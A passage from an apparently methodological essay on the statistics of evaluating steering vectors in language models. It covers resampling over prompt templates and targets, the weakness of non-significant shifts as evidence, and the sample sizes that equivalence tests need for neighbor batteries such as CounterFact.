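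Sahin and colleagues calculated their intervals over prompts instead. Their 225 prompts per condition came from only three story templates, about a food truck, a change of hair color and a library book. The intervals show how precisely they measured the effect on those templates, but not how much the effect might differ on a fourth template.

The same issue applies to the targets. Testing more neighbors of the Louvre still supports a conclusion about only one steering vector. To show that a method produces vectors specific to their targets, a researcher needs to test many targets and should then resample whole targets, along with their neighbors.

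### Why a non-significant shift is weak evidence

A side effect can be substantial without being statistically significant, yet researchers often treat a behavior as preserved when they find no significant change. Suppose ten neighbors shift toward Rome by an average of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95 percent interval for the average shift runs from about −0.3 to 1.9. It includes zero, so the shift isn't significant, but ten neighbors are too few to rule out an average shift almost half as large as the target's 4.0.

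The experiment on supplied text has a similar problem. Goyal and Daumé describe accuracy without any text as largely preserved, but for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the difference-of-means vector lowered that accuracy from 32 to 27 percent. With 500 independent questions, the 95 percent interval for that change would run from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 1, so the vector might have done no damage or might have removed about a third of the model's correct answers.

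Showing that the neighboring beliefs barely changed requires an equivalence test. The researcher must decide beforehand how large a shift would be acceptable, then check that the data exclude anything larger. If the limit is 0.5 in either direction, the 90 percent confidence interval for the neighbors' average shift must lie entirely between −0.5 and +0.5, which corresponds to a test at the usual 5 percent level.

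Such a test needs far more neighbors than most batteries contain. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and a true average shift of zero, a vector needs about 80 neighbors for an 80 percent chance of passing. With CounterFact's ten neighbors per edit, the interval would normally be about 1.7 wide, so even a perfectly specific vector would almost always fail.
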